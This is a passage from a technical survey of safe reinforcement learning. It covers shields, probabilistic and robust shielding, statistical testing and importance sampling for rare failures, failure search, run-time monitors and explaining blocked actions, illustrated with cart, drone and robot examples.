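Shielding often improves learning. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the filtered policies earned at least as much final reward as CPO and a standard algorithm that ended the episode at each violation. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

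Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern in MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds, to which they added hazards. In one world, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava to reach a goal. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents earned a high reward early and had only a few violations, which occurred because their shields allowed a small risk. In another world, an opponent patrolled the route and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent kept getting caught and earned little reward.

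The shield has an advantage in these comparisons because it starts with a model of the hazards, while the unshielded agent has to discover them by failing. Engineers may not have such a model. Pranger and Könighofer's tool also currently works only for small state spaces, because it has to list every state.

### Taking the shield away

A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to be safe. Suppose the cart's policy always accelerates, and a post-shield replaces each blocked action with braking. From rest at d = 10, the cart moves to d = 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and then stops. This policy earns the same reward as one that chooses to brake at the right moments, so we can't tell the two apart by their reward. Without the shield, the first policy hits the wall on its fifth step.

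Penalising the policy for proposing unsafe actions can discourage it from doing so, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never will. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the post-shield on after training.

Hamilton and colleagues measured this dependence by training 880 agents and testing them with the filter on and off. The table gives success rates for docking a simulated spacecraft, using one learning algorithm and a switching filter that simulates its backup controller.

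| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the agents succeeded every time with or without the filter. Training runs on the same task could also differ, with some producing an agent that depended on the filter and others not. Agents trained without a filter but penalized for each violation were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. Such training is acceptable only where violations do no harm, as in a simulator.

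Keeping the filter can help with more than safety, because a policy can learn to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless interventions. *FAITH* (2026), which describes a learned filter for complex robots, reports that reward fell when the policy had not trained through the filter.

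Sometimes a robot must run without its filter, for example because a large team can't share all its data at every step. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy with a filter and also rewards it for respecting the barrier condition. The paper applies this method to a humanoid robot and reports that it allows safe operation without the filter. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, policies trained with CBF-RL caused collisions in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in up to 67% with three.

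In the same study, a standard algorithm trained behind the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed. Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. The algorithm overvalued unsafe actions because the filter had corrected them, as with the accelerating cart. The training data also contained few near-collisions, so the policy had not learned how to respond to them. Learning only from the executed actions addressed the first cause and cut collisions to 8.0%. To address the second, the researchers generated artificial near-collisions, recorded what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to copy it. With both changes, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes.

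They also prove a bound for robots that control their speed directly. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds the barrier's speed limit by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. For the robot that must stay 1 metre from the wall, with α = 0.5, an excess of at most 0.1 metres per second keeps it at least 0.8 metres away.

However, a low training error means only that the excess is small on average over the training states. Gadipudi and colleagues can derive a limit on the probability of a collision only by assuming that those states cover the ones the robots will meet. When they ran policies trained with three robots and four obstacles on teams of sixteen robots, collisions occurred in 7% of episodes.

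## What can a shield guarantee when some risk must be accepted or the model is uncertain?

A classical shield forbids every action that could lead to a violation. This protects the cart on a dry floor, but on the slippery floor braking can fail any number of times in a row, so only a parked cart has no risk, and the shield would keep it parked forever. It would block even a gentle start at d = 10, although a cart that accelerated once and then braked would crash in only about one in a billion runs.

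Anyone who wants the cart to move must accept some risk. They also need to know how slippery the floor is, but may have only an estimate.

### Limiting the risk of each action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed blocking only actions that are much riskier than the safest one. The risk of an action is the probability of a later violation if the controller takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. A δ-shield, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, allows an action if

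δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it blocks nothing. For the cart at d = 7 and speed 3, braking has a risk of 3.7% and holding has a risk of 27.1%. A shield with δ = 0.5 blocks holding because half of 27.1% is more than 3.7%, while a shield with δ = 0.1 allows it because a tenth of 27.1% is less than 3.7%.

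This rule doesn't help the parked cart. Its safest action has zero risk, so the shield blocks any action with a positive risk unless δ is 0. An additive version avoids this by allowing any action whose risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount.

Neither version limits the total probability of a violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small counterexample, adapted here to a delivery robot. The robot must cross a road at the end of its trip, with a 10% chance of an accident. On the way, it can take a shortcut through a car park and another through a rail yard, each with a further 10% chance of an accident. The limit for the whole trip is 20%.

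Without shortcuts, the robot has an accident in 10% of trips. With one shortcut, the risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is within the limit. With both, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. At both the car park and the rail yard, the shield calculates a risk of 19% for the shortcut because it assumes that the robot will be careful from then on. A δ-shield therefore allows both shortcuts if δ is below about 0.53, and the robot exceeds the limit. If δ is higher, it blocks both, although either one alone would be acceptable.

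To do better, the shield must record whether the robot has already cut through the car park. Many shields don't keep such a record. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it out to keep the calculation manageable. Its shield allows actions that have a high enough chance of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. If there are none, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. The list of allowed actions doesn't depend on how much risk the robot has already taken.

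### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory solves the robot's problem, but not every problem. Heck and colleagues define two requirements for a shield:

- Safety: whatever policy runs behind the shield, the total probability of a violation stays within the limit.
- Permissiveness: the shield never changes the actions of a policy that already keeps within the limit.

When the limit is zero, the classical shield meets both requirements. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can meet both.

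In their example, a gust of wind blows a drone to the left or right of a tower with equal probability. On either side, the drone can turn back safely, or it can deliver its parcel but will then certainly crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 50%.

| On the left | On the right | Probability of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | Turn back | 0% | Yes |
| Deliver | Turn back | 50% | Yes |
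| Turn back | Deliver | 50% | Yes |
| Deliver | Deliver | 100% | No |

Suppose the gust has blown the drone to the left and the policy proposes to deliver. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the policy that delivers only on the left, whose risk is within the limit. A permissive shield must therefore allow delivery on the left and, by the same argument, on the right. But then it also allows the policy that delivers on both sides, under which the drone crashes in every run.

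More memory or computing power would not help, because neither would reveal what the policy would have done if the drone had been on the other side. The same difficulty arises with a 5% limit if the gust occurs in only one run in ten and the drone is otherwise safe.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield can still work if it makes an assumption about the runs that did not happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the policy would have taken the safest actions in those runs. It adds up the extra risk from choices in the current run, and once the total would exceed the limit, it allows only the safest actions. Their pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have taken the most dangerous actions, and allows a risky choice only if the total risk would stay within the limit even then.

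Both shields work reasonably well for the delivery robot. The road crossing uses 10 of the 20 percentage points, which leaves 10. The optimistic shield allows the car park, which uses 9 points, and then blocks the rail yard, which would use another 8.1. The pessimistic shield blocks the car park but then allows the rail yard, because the trip's risk can no longer exceed 19%.

In the drone example, the optimistic shield allows delivery on both sides, so the drone can crash in every run. This shield meets the permissiveness requirement but guarantees safety only in a weak sense: the choices in any single run match those of some acceptable policy. The pessimistic shield is safe, but it blocks delivery on both sides.

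A better solution for the drone is to decide in advance which risks to allow. The shield could allow delivery only on the left, or only on the right. It could also allow delivery in up to 30% of the runs that go left and 70% of those that go right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning it is safe but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. There are usually many saturated shields, each ruling out different acceptable policies, so someone has to choose between them.

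The researchers prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they approach one gradually, using a log of choices that a policy has proposed:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice in the log, together with the history that led to it, and tentatively allow it.
3. Calculate the highest probability of a violation under any policy that the shield now allows.
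4. If this is within the limit, keep the new permission. Otherwise, withdraw it.

The shield is safe at every stage, but the order of the log matters because a useless permission granted early can use up some of the allowed risk, leaving too little for a valuable one later.

An online version needs no log. It collects choices while the policy runs and updates the shield after each episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the policy proposes it. Updating during an episode would be unsafe because a new shield would allow the drone to deliver on whichever side the gust had blown it to, and the drone would crash in every run.

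Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, the power management of a battery-driven device, and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows some results for policies trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of choices the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Built from a log |
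|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20.4% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Power management, 5% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 83.9% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Small drone task, 20% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Large drone task, 20% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

In the power management task, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing, and the policy violated the constraint almost ten times as often as the limit allows. In the large drone task, the same kind of shield stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the new shields. An engineer could not rely on it to stay within the limit, because its rule doesn't guarantee that. The optimistic shield was no better than the additive δ-shield in these tests, and the pessimistic shield was overly conservative, like the classical shield.

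With the shields built from logs, the violation probability reached the limit in all four rows. A policy optimized only for reward will take whatever risk the shield allows, so engineers should set the limit at a level of risk they would accept in practice.

The overhead was moderate. With a 20% limit, the online shield handled 700 to 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. It used 72 to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield used at most about 11. In most cases, 40,000 recorded steps were enough to make a shield built from a log nearly as permissive as it could become. The largest model had about 87,000 states. All of these guarantees hold only if the transition probabilities are known exactly.

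### Learning the probabilities from samples

Suppose nobody knows how slippery the cart's floor is, and the cart fails to brake in one of 20 trials. The obvious estimate of the failure probability is 5%, half the true value of 10%. Under this estimate, a cart that brakes immediately from d = 7 and speed 3 crashes in 1.0% of runs. An engineer might then promise that at most 2% of runs will crash, although the true rate is 3.7% and no policy can lower it.

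*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range and builds the shield for the worst probabilities in it. At 95% confidence, one failure in 20 trials gives a range of 0.1% to 25% for the failure probability. At 25%, the cart would crash in about 20% of runs, so the engineer could not promise even a 5% limit. If 2,000 trials produced 200 failures, the range would shrink to between 8.7% and 11.4%. In the worst case, the cart would then crash in 4.8% of runs, so the engineer could promise the 5% limit.

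The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. The first is the limit on how often a run may contain a violation, such as 5%. The second is the confidence, based on the samples, that all the ranges contain the true values and that the limit holds both during and after training. This might be 95%. If a range misses the true value, the limit may not hold. A given confidence is harder to reach with a larger model. For 95% confidence overall with a thousand unknown probabilities, each range needs a confidence of 99.995%.

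The method has three further requirements:

- Someone must sample every action in every state that matters for safety, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did this in a simulator.
- The part of the model that matters for safety must have a finite number of states.
- The engineer must know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. Without this, no number of trials can rule out an event that has not happened yet.

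Their shield also avoids the drone's dilemma. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a violation budget for each possible next state, and the shield enforces these budgets. Their average, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, must not exceed the current budget. The drone starts with a budget of 50%. Before the gust, it could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which would allow it to deliver only on the left. It could also do the reverse, or assign 50% to each side and deliver in half of all runs.

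*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already developed a method of this type for known models. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows their shield is safe and that, under mild conditions, the shield still allows a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem covers shields that receive only the choices the policy actually makes. Here, the agent also commits in advance to how much risk it will take in states it may never reach.

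The researchers tested their shield on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Whenever they could build the robust shield, it met the required safety probability. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build it because the ranges were too wide for any policy to qualify. A shield based on simple estimates often earned more reward, but it frequently missed the safety requirement when samples were scarce. As the number of samples grew, the robust shield's reward approached that of a shield with a perfect model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to distinguish a safety probability of 99% from one of 95%, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than these measurements.

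### Learning the risk from experience

The budgets can make learning harder because the agent has to choose one for every possible next state. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a simpler rule. They train a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. At each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's action and then handing control to the backup policy. The shield permits the action if this risk is below the allowance for that step, and otherwise lets the backup policy choose.

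The allowances for all the steps must add up to no more than the total limit. For a limit of 5% over 100 steps, each step could have an allowance of 0.05%. If the backup policy has almost no risk of its own from the start, the total probability of a violation then stays within about 5%, whereas a δ-shield sets no limit on the total. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that equal allowances are usually too cautious because most steps use much less than their share. They therefore also describe a version that subtracts only each step's immediate risk and carries the rest forward.

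The guarantee depends on how the shield obtains its risk estimates:

- With a known model, it calculates the risk exactly, and the limit holds from the first training step.
- With a model estimated from experience, the limit holds at a stated confidence once the agent has tried every action often enough in every state.
- With no model, it learns the risk directly by trial and error. The limit holds once the estimates have converged, which the theorem promises only after unlimited training. It doesn't limit the violations that occur before then.

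The theory for the learned versions also assumes that an action that is too risky in the long run already looks too risky over a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, since it will soon crash.

Estimating the model can require an enormous amount of experience. The required number of visits grows with the number of states and with the square of the horizon divided by the allowance. For the cart, with 40 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an allowance of 0.05%, this comes to on the order of 100 billion visits for each action in each state, leaving out a constant factor. These visits include accelerating right beside the wall, so outside a simulator the cart would have to crash many times before the guarantee applied.

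In practice, RECREG did well with much less data. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on small navigation and control tasks, with ten training runs on each. Over the last 100 episodes of training, it reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the failures were in larger state spaces. These figures don't show how many violations happened earlier in training.

With a known model, RECREG earned more reward than the budget method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Each method's measured safety fell below its requirement on one task, by at most about one percentage point, which could be sampling error. The budget method can in principle come closer to the best safe policy, but only if the agent learns how to use its budgets.

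Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural world model for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. RECREG had a low violation rate there and a higher return than the other methods, but the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough. *ProSh* (2025) also works without a known model and gives each state a budget, but the budget covers expected cost, so it has the same weakness as any limit on an average.

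A probabilistic logic shield also avoids modelling the whole environment. It uses safety rules to calculate the probability that each action is safe in the next step. It multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each action by this number and rescales the results so that they add to 1. But because it looks only one step ahead, it can let a cart pass the last point at which it could brake in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the method to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A network learns the probability that a whole option will be safe by combining the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, three steps that are each 99% safe make an option that is about 97% safe.

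This shield makes dangerous options less likely but does not set a limit on violations. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between an option that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe. The shield changes the proportions to 90% and 10%, which lowers the probability of a violation from 50% to 18%. If both options were 10% safe, the shield would change nothing. Ascari and colleagues prove that the quantity the network learns is well defined, provided every option ends within a fixed number of steps, but they do not prove that violations stay below any particular level.

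The tests used two simulated city maps. On the first, the vehicle had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action. Shielding whole options there reduced violations during training by 75% compared with shielding single steps, and by 98% if the network had learned the risks beforehand. The second map was larger and required a long detour. On that map, the method with prior learning reached the goal with almost no violations, while the policies with single-step shields never learned to reach it.

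These results depend on favourable conditions. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options themselves, assumed that the safety rules were correct and used sensors without noise. Learning the risks beforehand also requires recorded runs of the options, including the dangerous ones.

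## What can testing show when proof is out of reach?

Many controllers are too large to verify, or work in environments that nobody can model well enough to build a shield. Engineers can still run such a controller many times and count the violations. They don't need to see inside the network, so a buyer can test a controller even if the vendor keeps its design secret. As with the robust shields built from samples, the result is an upper bound on the probability of a violation and a level of confidence that the bound is correct.

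### Counting violations

Suppose a policy violates its constraint in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Three hundred runs without a violation support a violation rate of at most about 1%, and supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million such runs.

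The cart example shows what the 95% means. On the slippery floor, the early braker crashes in 3.7% of runs from d = 7 and speed 3. If many testers each ran the policy 80 times from this start, about one in twenty would see no crash. They would report a bound slightly below the true rate, and the other 95% or so would report bounds above it.

If k of the n runs contain a violation, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p that solves

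Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k violations or fewer. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. A tester who expects one violation and still wants to show 1% should plan 473 runs. Adding runs until the result looks good would invalidate the bound, so a test that may stop early needs a sequential method designed for that.

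The runs must also be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects instead of trials. If a robot hand grasps ten objects thirty times each without a failure, the 300 successful runs count as only ten samples, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the hand fails on at most 26% of objects.

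*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to twelve policies, trained with four algorithms on three simulated robot tasks. Each policy ran 10,000 times in each setting. A run counted as a failure if the robot exceeded its cost budget or did not complete the task, so a policy could not pass by ending its runs early. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound of at most 5% on its probability of failure.

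Only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with a trust region and a Lagrange multiplier. One failed in 0.81% of runs, with an upper bound of 1.04%, and the other in 2.87%, with an upper bound of 3.28%. The same algorithm's policy for the third task failed in 4.60% of runs, which is below the limit, but it did not pass because its upper bound was 5.10%. Each algorithm produced only one policy per task, which is too few to rank the algorithms.

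### Checking a specification on sampled runs

Statistical model checking applies the same counting to specifications in temporal logic:

1. The engineer writes a specification that a finite run can settle, such as "the cart stops within 20 steps, and d > 2 until it does".
2. The computer simulates a run and checks it against the specification.
3. It repeats this until it has enough runs for the chosen error and confidence.

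Goodall and Belardinelli use a formula that requires at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs to estimate the probability of a violation to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. Estimating it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, however large the network or the state space. Estimating it to within one in a million at the same confidence takes about 1.8 trillion runs.

An upper bound on the probability of a violation takes far fewer runs. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses an algorithm that returns counterexamples or, if it finds none, guarantees with the chosen confidence that this probability is at most ε. By the calculation above, that takes about 3/ε clean runs at 95% confidence. All of these guarantees assume that the simulated runs are independent and match the conditions of use. A finite run also can't confirm that "always d ≥ 1" will hold after it ends.

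Conformal prediction gives a margin as well as a count. Suppose a tester runs the cart 19 times, records its smallest distance from the wall in each run, and finds that the lowest of these distances is 2 cells. If the next run happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to come closest to the wall. The chance that the next run comes closer than 2 cells is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

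This 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the tester could have collected, and the risk after a particular set may be higher. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for this variation when the controller has a safety filter. After N runs with k failures, the probability that the next run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For 19 clean runs, the average of this distribution is 95%, but a tester who wants 95% confidence can claim only that at least 85% of runs are safe. Claiming at least 95% takes 59 clean runs, the same number as with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

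Engineers can also apply conformal prediction to part of a controller. They might record how far off a robot's predictions of pedestrians' positions were in past runs, then make the robot keep that much further away. The method works for any predictor, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probability.

### Making rare failures more common

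Ordinary testing is slow at estimating rare failures. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. Importance sampling, a form of rare-event simulation, gets more information from each run:

1. Change the test conditions so that failures happen more often.
2. Run the controller under the new conditions.
3. Give each failed run a weight, which is its probability under the real conditions divided by its probability under the test conditions.
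4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including the safe ones.

Suppose the cart is at d = 9 with speed 1 on the slippery floor and always brakes. It crashes only if nine braking attempts in a row fail, which happens in 0.1⁹ of runs, or one in a billion. If the tester raises the failure probability of each attempt from 0.1 to 0.9, about 39% of runs end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by (0.1/0.9)⁹, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the estimate is 0.39 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion. With 1,000 runs, its typical error is about 4%, whereas 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly show no crash.

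The estimate is correct on average if every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the test, but the tester may overlook a kind of failure. Suppose a cable comes loose in one run in 100,000 and the brakes then never work. If the tester doesn't make this event more frequent, 1,000 runs will probably not include it. The estimate will then stay near one in a billion, although the true crash rate is about one in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem under-coverage. When such a failure does appear, its weight can be so large that it dominates the estimate.

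Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights by drawing only a share α of the runs from the region where they expect failures, and the rest from the ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − β,

true rate ≤ estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7 · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

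where N is the number of runs and V is the variance of the weighted results. The proof assumes that the tester knows both distributions well enough to compute the weights.

The method was tested on two simulated systems with conventional controllers. For a car braking behind another car, the gap between the bound on the failure rate and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. For a quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling.

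The bound is less useful for very rare failures. At 95% confidence, its last term is at least 8.6/N, even if the variance is zero. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million would take more than eight million runs, whereas an ordinary test would take three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can produce a good estimate of a rare failure rate with far fewer runs than this bound needs to be useful.

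In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test a learned policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. They trained a second network to predict failures and used it to choose difficult terrain. About 120,000 weighted runs gave a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. By their calculation, ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

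Another test used a real robot arm whose task was to place a banana on a plate. Fifty weighted trials gave a failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. Because the weights were so unequal, the fifty trials provided only about as much information as twelve equally weighted ones.

During a long test run, the most dangerous disturbance may depend on what has already happened. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore makes the sampling distribution depend on the current state. Its estimates were more accurate than those of ordinary sampling on four systems.

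### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to fix a controller may only need an example of a failure. A search tries a starting state or a disturbance, scores how close the run came to a violation, and uses the score to choose the next attempt. The search can use an optimisation algorithm or a trained adversary, a second policy rewarded for making the first one fail. If the search finds a failure, engineers can replay that run, but failing to find one does not prove that the controller always satisfies its constraints.

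*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compared several searches with random testing on four well-trained policies. The table shows the number of failures in 100,000 random runs, then the average number of runs each method took to find its first failure. The paper's own method, PRT, spreads its tests widely but starts with the cases the tester expects to be hardest. MDPFuzz looks for runs with low reward, and its figures leave out 2,000 preparatory runs.

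| Task | Failures in 100,000 random runs | Random | PRT | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz was the fastest method on Mountain Car but slower than random testing on Cart Pole. Lin and colleagues explain that a well-trained policy earns a high reward almost everywhere, so the reward does little to guide a search. PRT depends instead on the tester's idea of what is difficult, which may be wrong.

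None of these searches measures how often a policy fails. On Cart Pole, the random runs show that the real failure rate is about 0.23%. PRT found its first failure after 63 runs on average, and treating that as a failure rate would give 1.6%, about seven times the real rate.

The difference can be much larger. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner is not a neural network, but the test treats it as a black box. In each simulated run, a car cut in front of the truck while errors disturbed the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, 2,000 runs produced no collision. When a trained adversary chose the errors, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision.

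The 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned to cause collisions. The 2,000 collision-free runs support an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision rate under random errors. A second search used a diffusion model to generate errors and caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs. But its collisions involved more likely errors and were more varied than the adversary's, which mostly repeated similar patterns. Searches can also find failures that no planner could prevent. In four of the nine collisions from the diffusion model, avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than the truck can.

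### Simulators, changing conditions and retraining

A test result applies to one version of the policy under the conditions of the test. Most large tests run in a simulator, and Warner and colleagues did not examine how well their simulator matches real driving. Small differences in conditions can greatly change the result. One policy that passed the test by GS and colleagues failed in 2.9% of runs without noise, 3.0% with noise on its actions, and 68% when the same level of noise was added to its observations as well.

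Real trials can correct a simulated result. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of a million simulated runs. Engineers repeat 100 of these scenarios on the real robot, and the policy fails in three more of them than it did in simulation. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 4%, but most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the 100 real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) seeks confidence intervals for real performance in this situation, where real trials are the standard but cost too much to repeat thousands of times.

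Conditions can also change after the test. If the cart's floor becomes more slippery and 20% of braking attempts fail instead of 10%, the early braker's crash rate rises from 3.7% to 13.6%. More runs on the old floor would not have revealed this. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions, including one that keeps adjusting its intervals as new results arrive. Other versions assume a limit on how much conditions can change and widen the margin to match.

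Retraining creates a new policy, which may be worse than the old one. When He et al. further trained a policy for a simulated two-armed robot on randomly chosen examples, its failure rate rose from 14.4% to 20.7%. *DreamTest* (2026), a search method, takes failures recorded during training and replays them on the final policy, because the policy may have since learned to avoid them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends a guarantee to an updated policy by calculating how far the update could shift the states the system encounters.

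Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a policy, all slightly too dangerous. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Testing each version at a stricter confidence level, here 99.75%, keeps the overall chance below 5%.

### Checking the assumptions at run time

A run-time monitor can detect some of these changes while the controller is running. It compares what happens with what the test assumed, and raises an alarm or switches to a backup controller when the two differ too much.

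For the cart, the monitor could raise an alarm if three or more of the last ten braking attempts failed. If the failure probability is still 10%, a given set of ten attempts triggers a false alarm 7% of the time. If it has risen to 50%, the monitor detects this 95% of the time. Requiring four failures would cut false alarms to 1% but detect the change only 83% of the time. The cart brakes only three or four times per approach, so collecting ten attempts takes about three approaches, and the cart may crash before then.

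Other monitors try to predict failure from the current situation. He and colleagues used their failure-predicting network to decide when to switch from the original policy to one trained on difficult cases. On the two-armed robot, the monitor switched policies in 124 of 1,000 runs. This prevented 19 failures and caused 8 new ones, so the failure rate fell from 14.4% to 13.3%. The network's score ranks situations by risk but is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.65 does not mean a 65% chance of failure.

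Engineers who add a monitor have to test the whole system, including the monitor, the switch and the backup controller. The monitor must also raise the alarm while a safe action is still available.

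## How can an operator be shown why an action was blocked?

When a shield blocks an action, an operator may see only that the machine has done something unexpected. For the cart, an engineer can explain any block with the formula for the distance each new speed requires. Most shields have no such formula, only a table of the allowed actions in each state. The method that fills the table is rigorous, but the table doesn't record why an action is missing.

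These tables can be very large. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield with 1,430,000 cells for a player who must keep a ball bouncing. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the researchers merged them into 2,972 regions without changing what the shield allows. A shield for a voltage converter shrank from 136,800 cells to 571 regions. Merging saves memory, but few operators would read hundreds of regions, and a region still doesn't show why an action is blocked. Brorholt and colleagues note that explaining why a state counts as unsafe would help engineers debug their models.

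### Three levels of explanation

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain a shield with three kinds of tree, which give increasingly detailed reasons. They build the trees from the same world model and specification as the shield. For every state s and action a, the computer first calculates the risk of a violation within the next h steps:

risk(s, h) = the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from s

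risk(s, a, h) = Σ (over next states s′) P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The risk of an action is therefore the average risk of the states it can lead to. The user sets a threshold ε, and an action counts as safe if its risk is at most ε.

The operator starts with the category tree. This is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state, and it sorts states into four categories:

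- safe: every action has a risk of at most ε;
- critical: some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it;
- dangerous: every action exceeds the threshold, although no violation has happened yet, and the shield allows only the action with the lowest risk;
- unsafe: the system has already violated the constraint.

On the dry floor with ε = 0, 24 of the cart's 40 states are safe, 12 are critical, and the other four, where a crash is unavoidable, are dangerous. If ε is above 0, an operator should not take "safe" to mean that the whole run is safe, because the risks add up over the run, as they do with a δ-shield.

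The action tree covers all the states that end at the same leaf of the category tree. For critical states, it shows which actions the shield allows. For dangerous states, it shows which action has the lowest risk.

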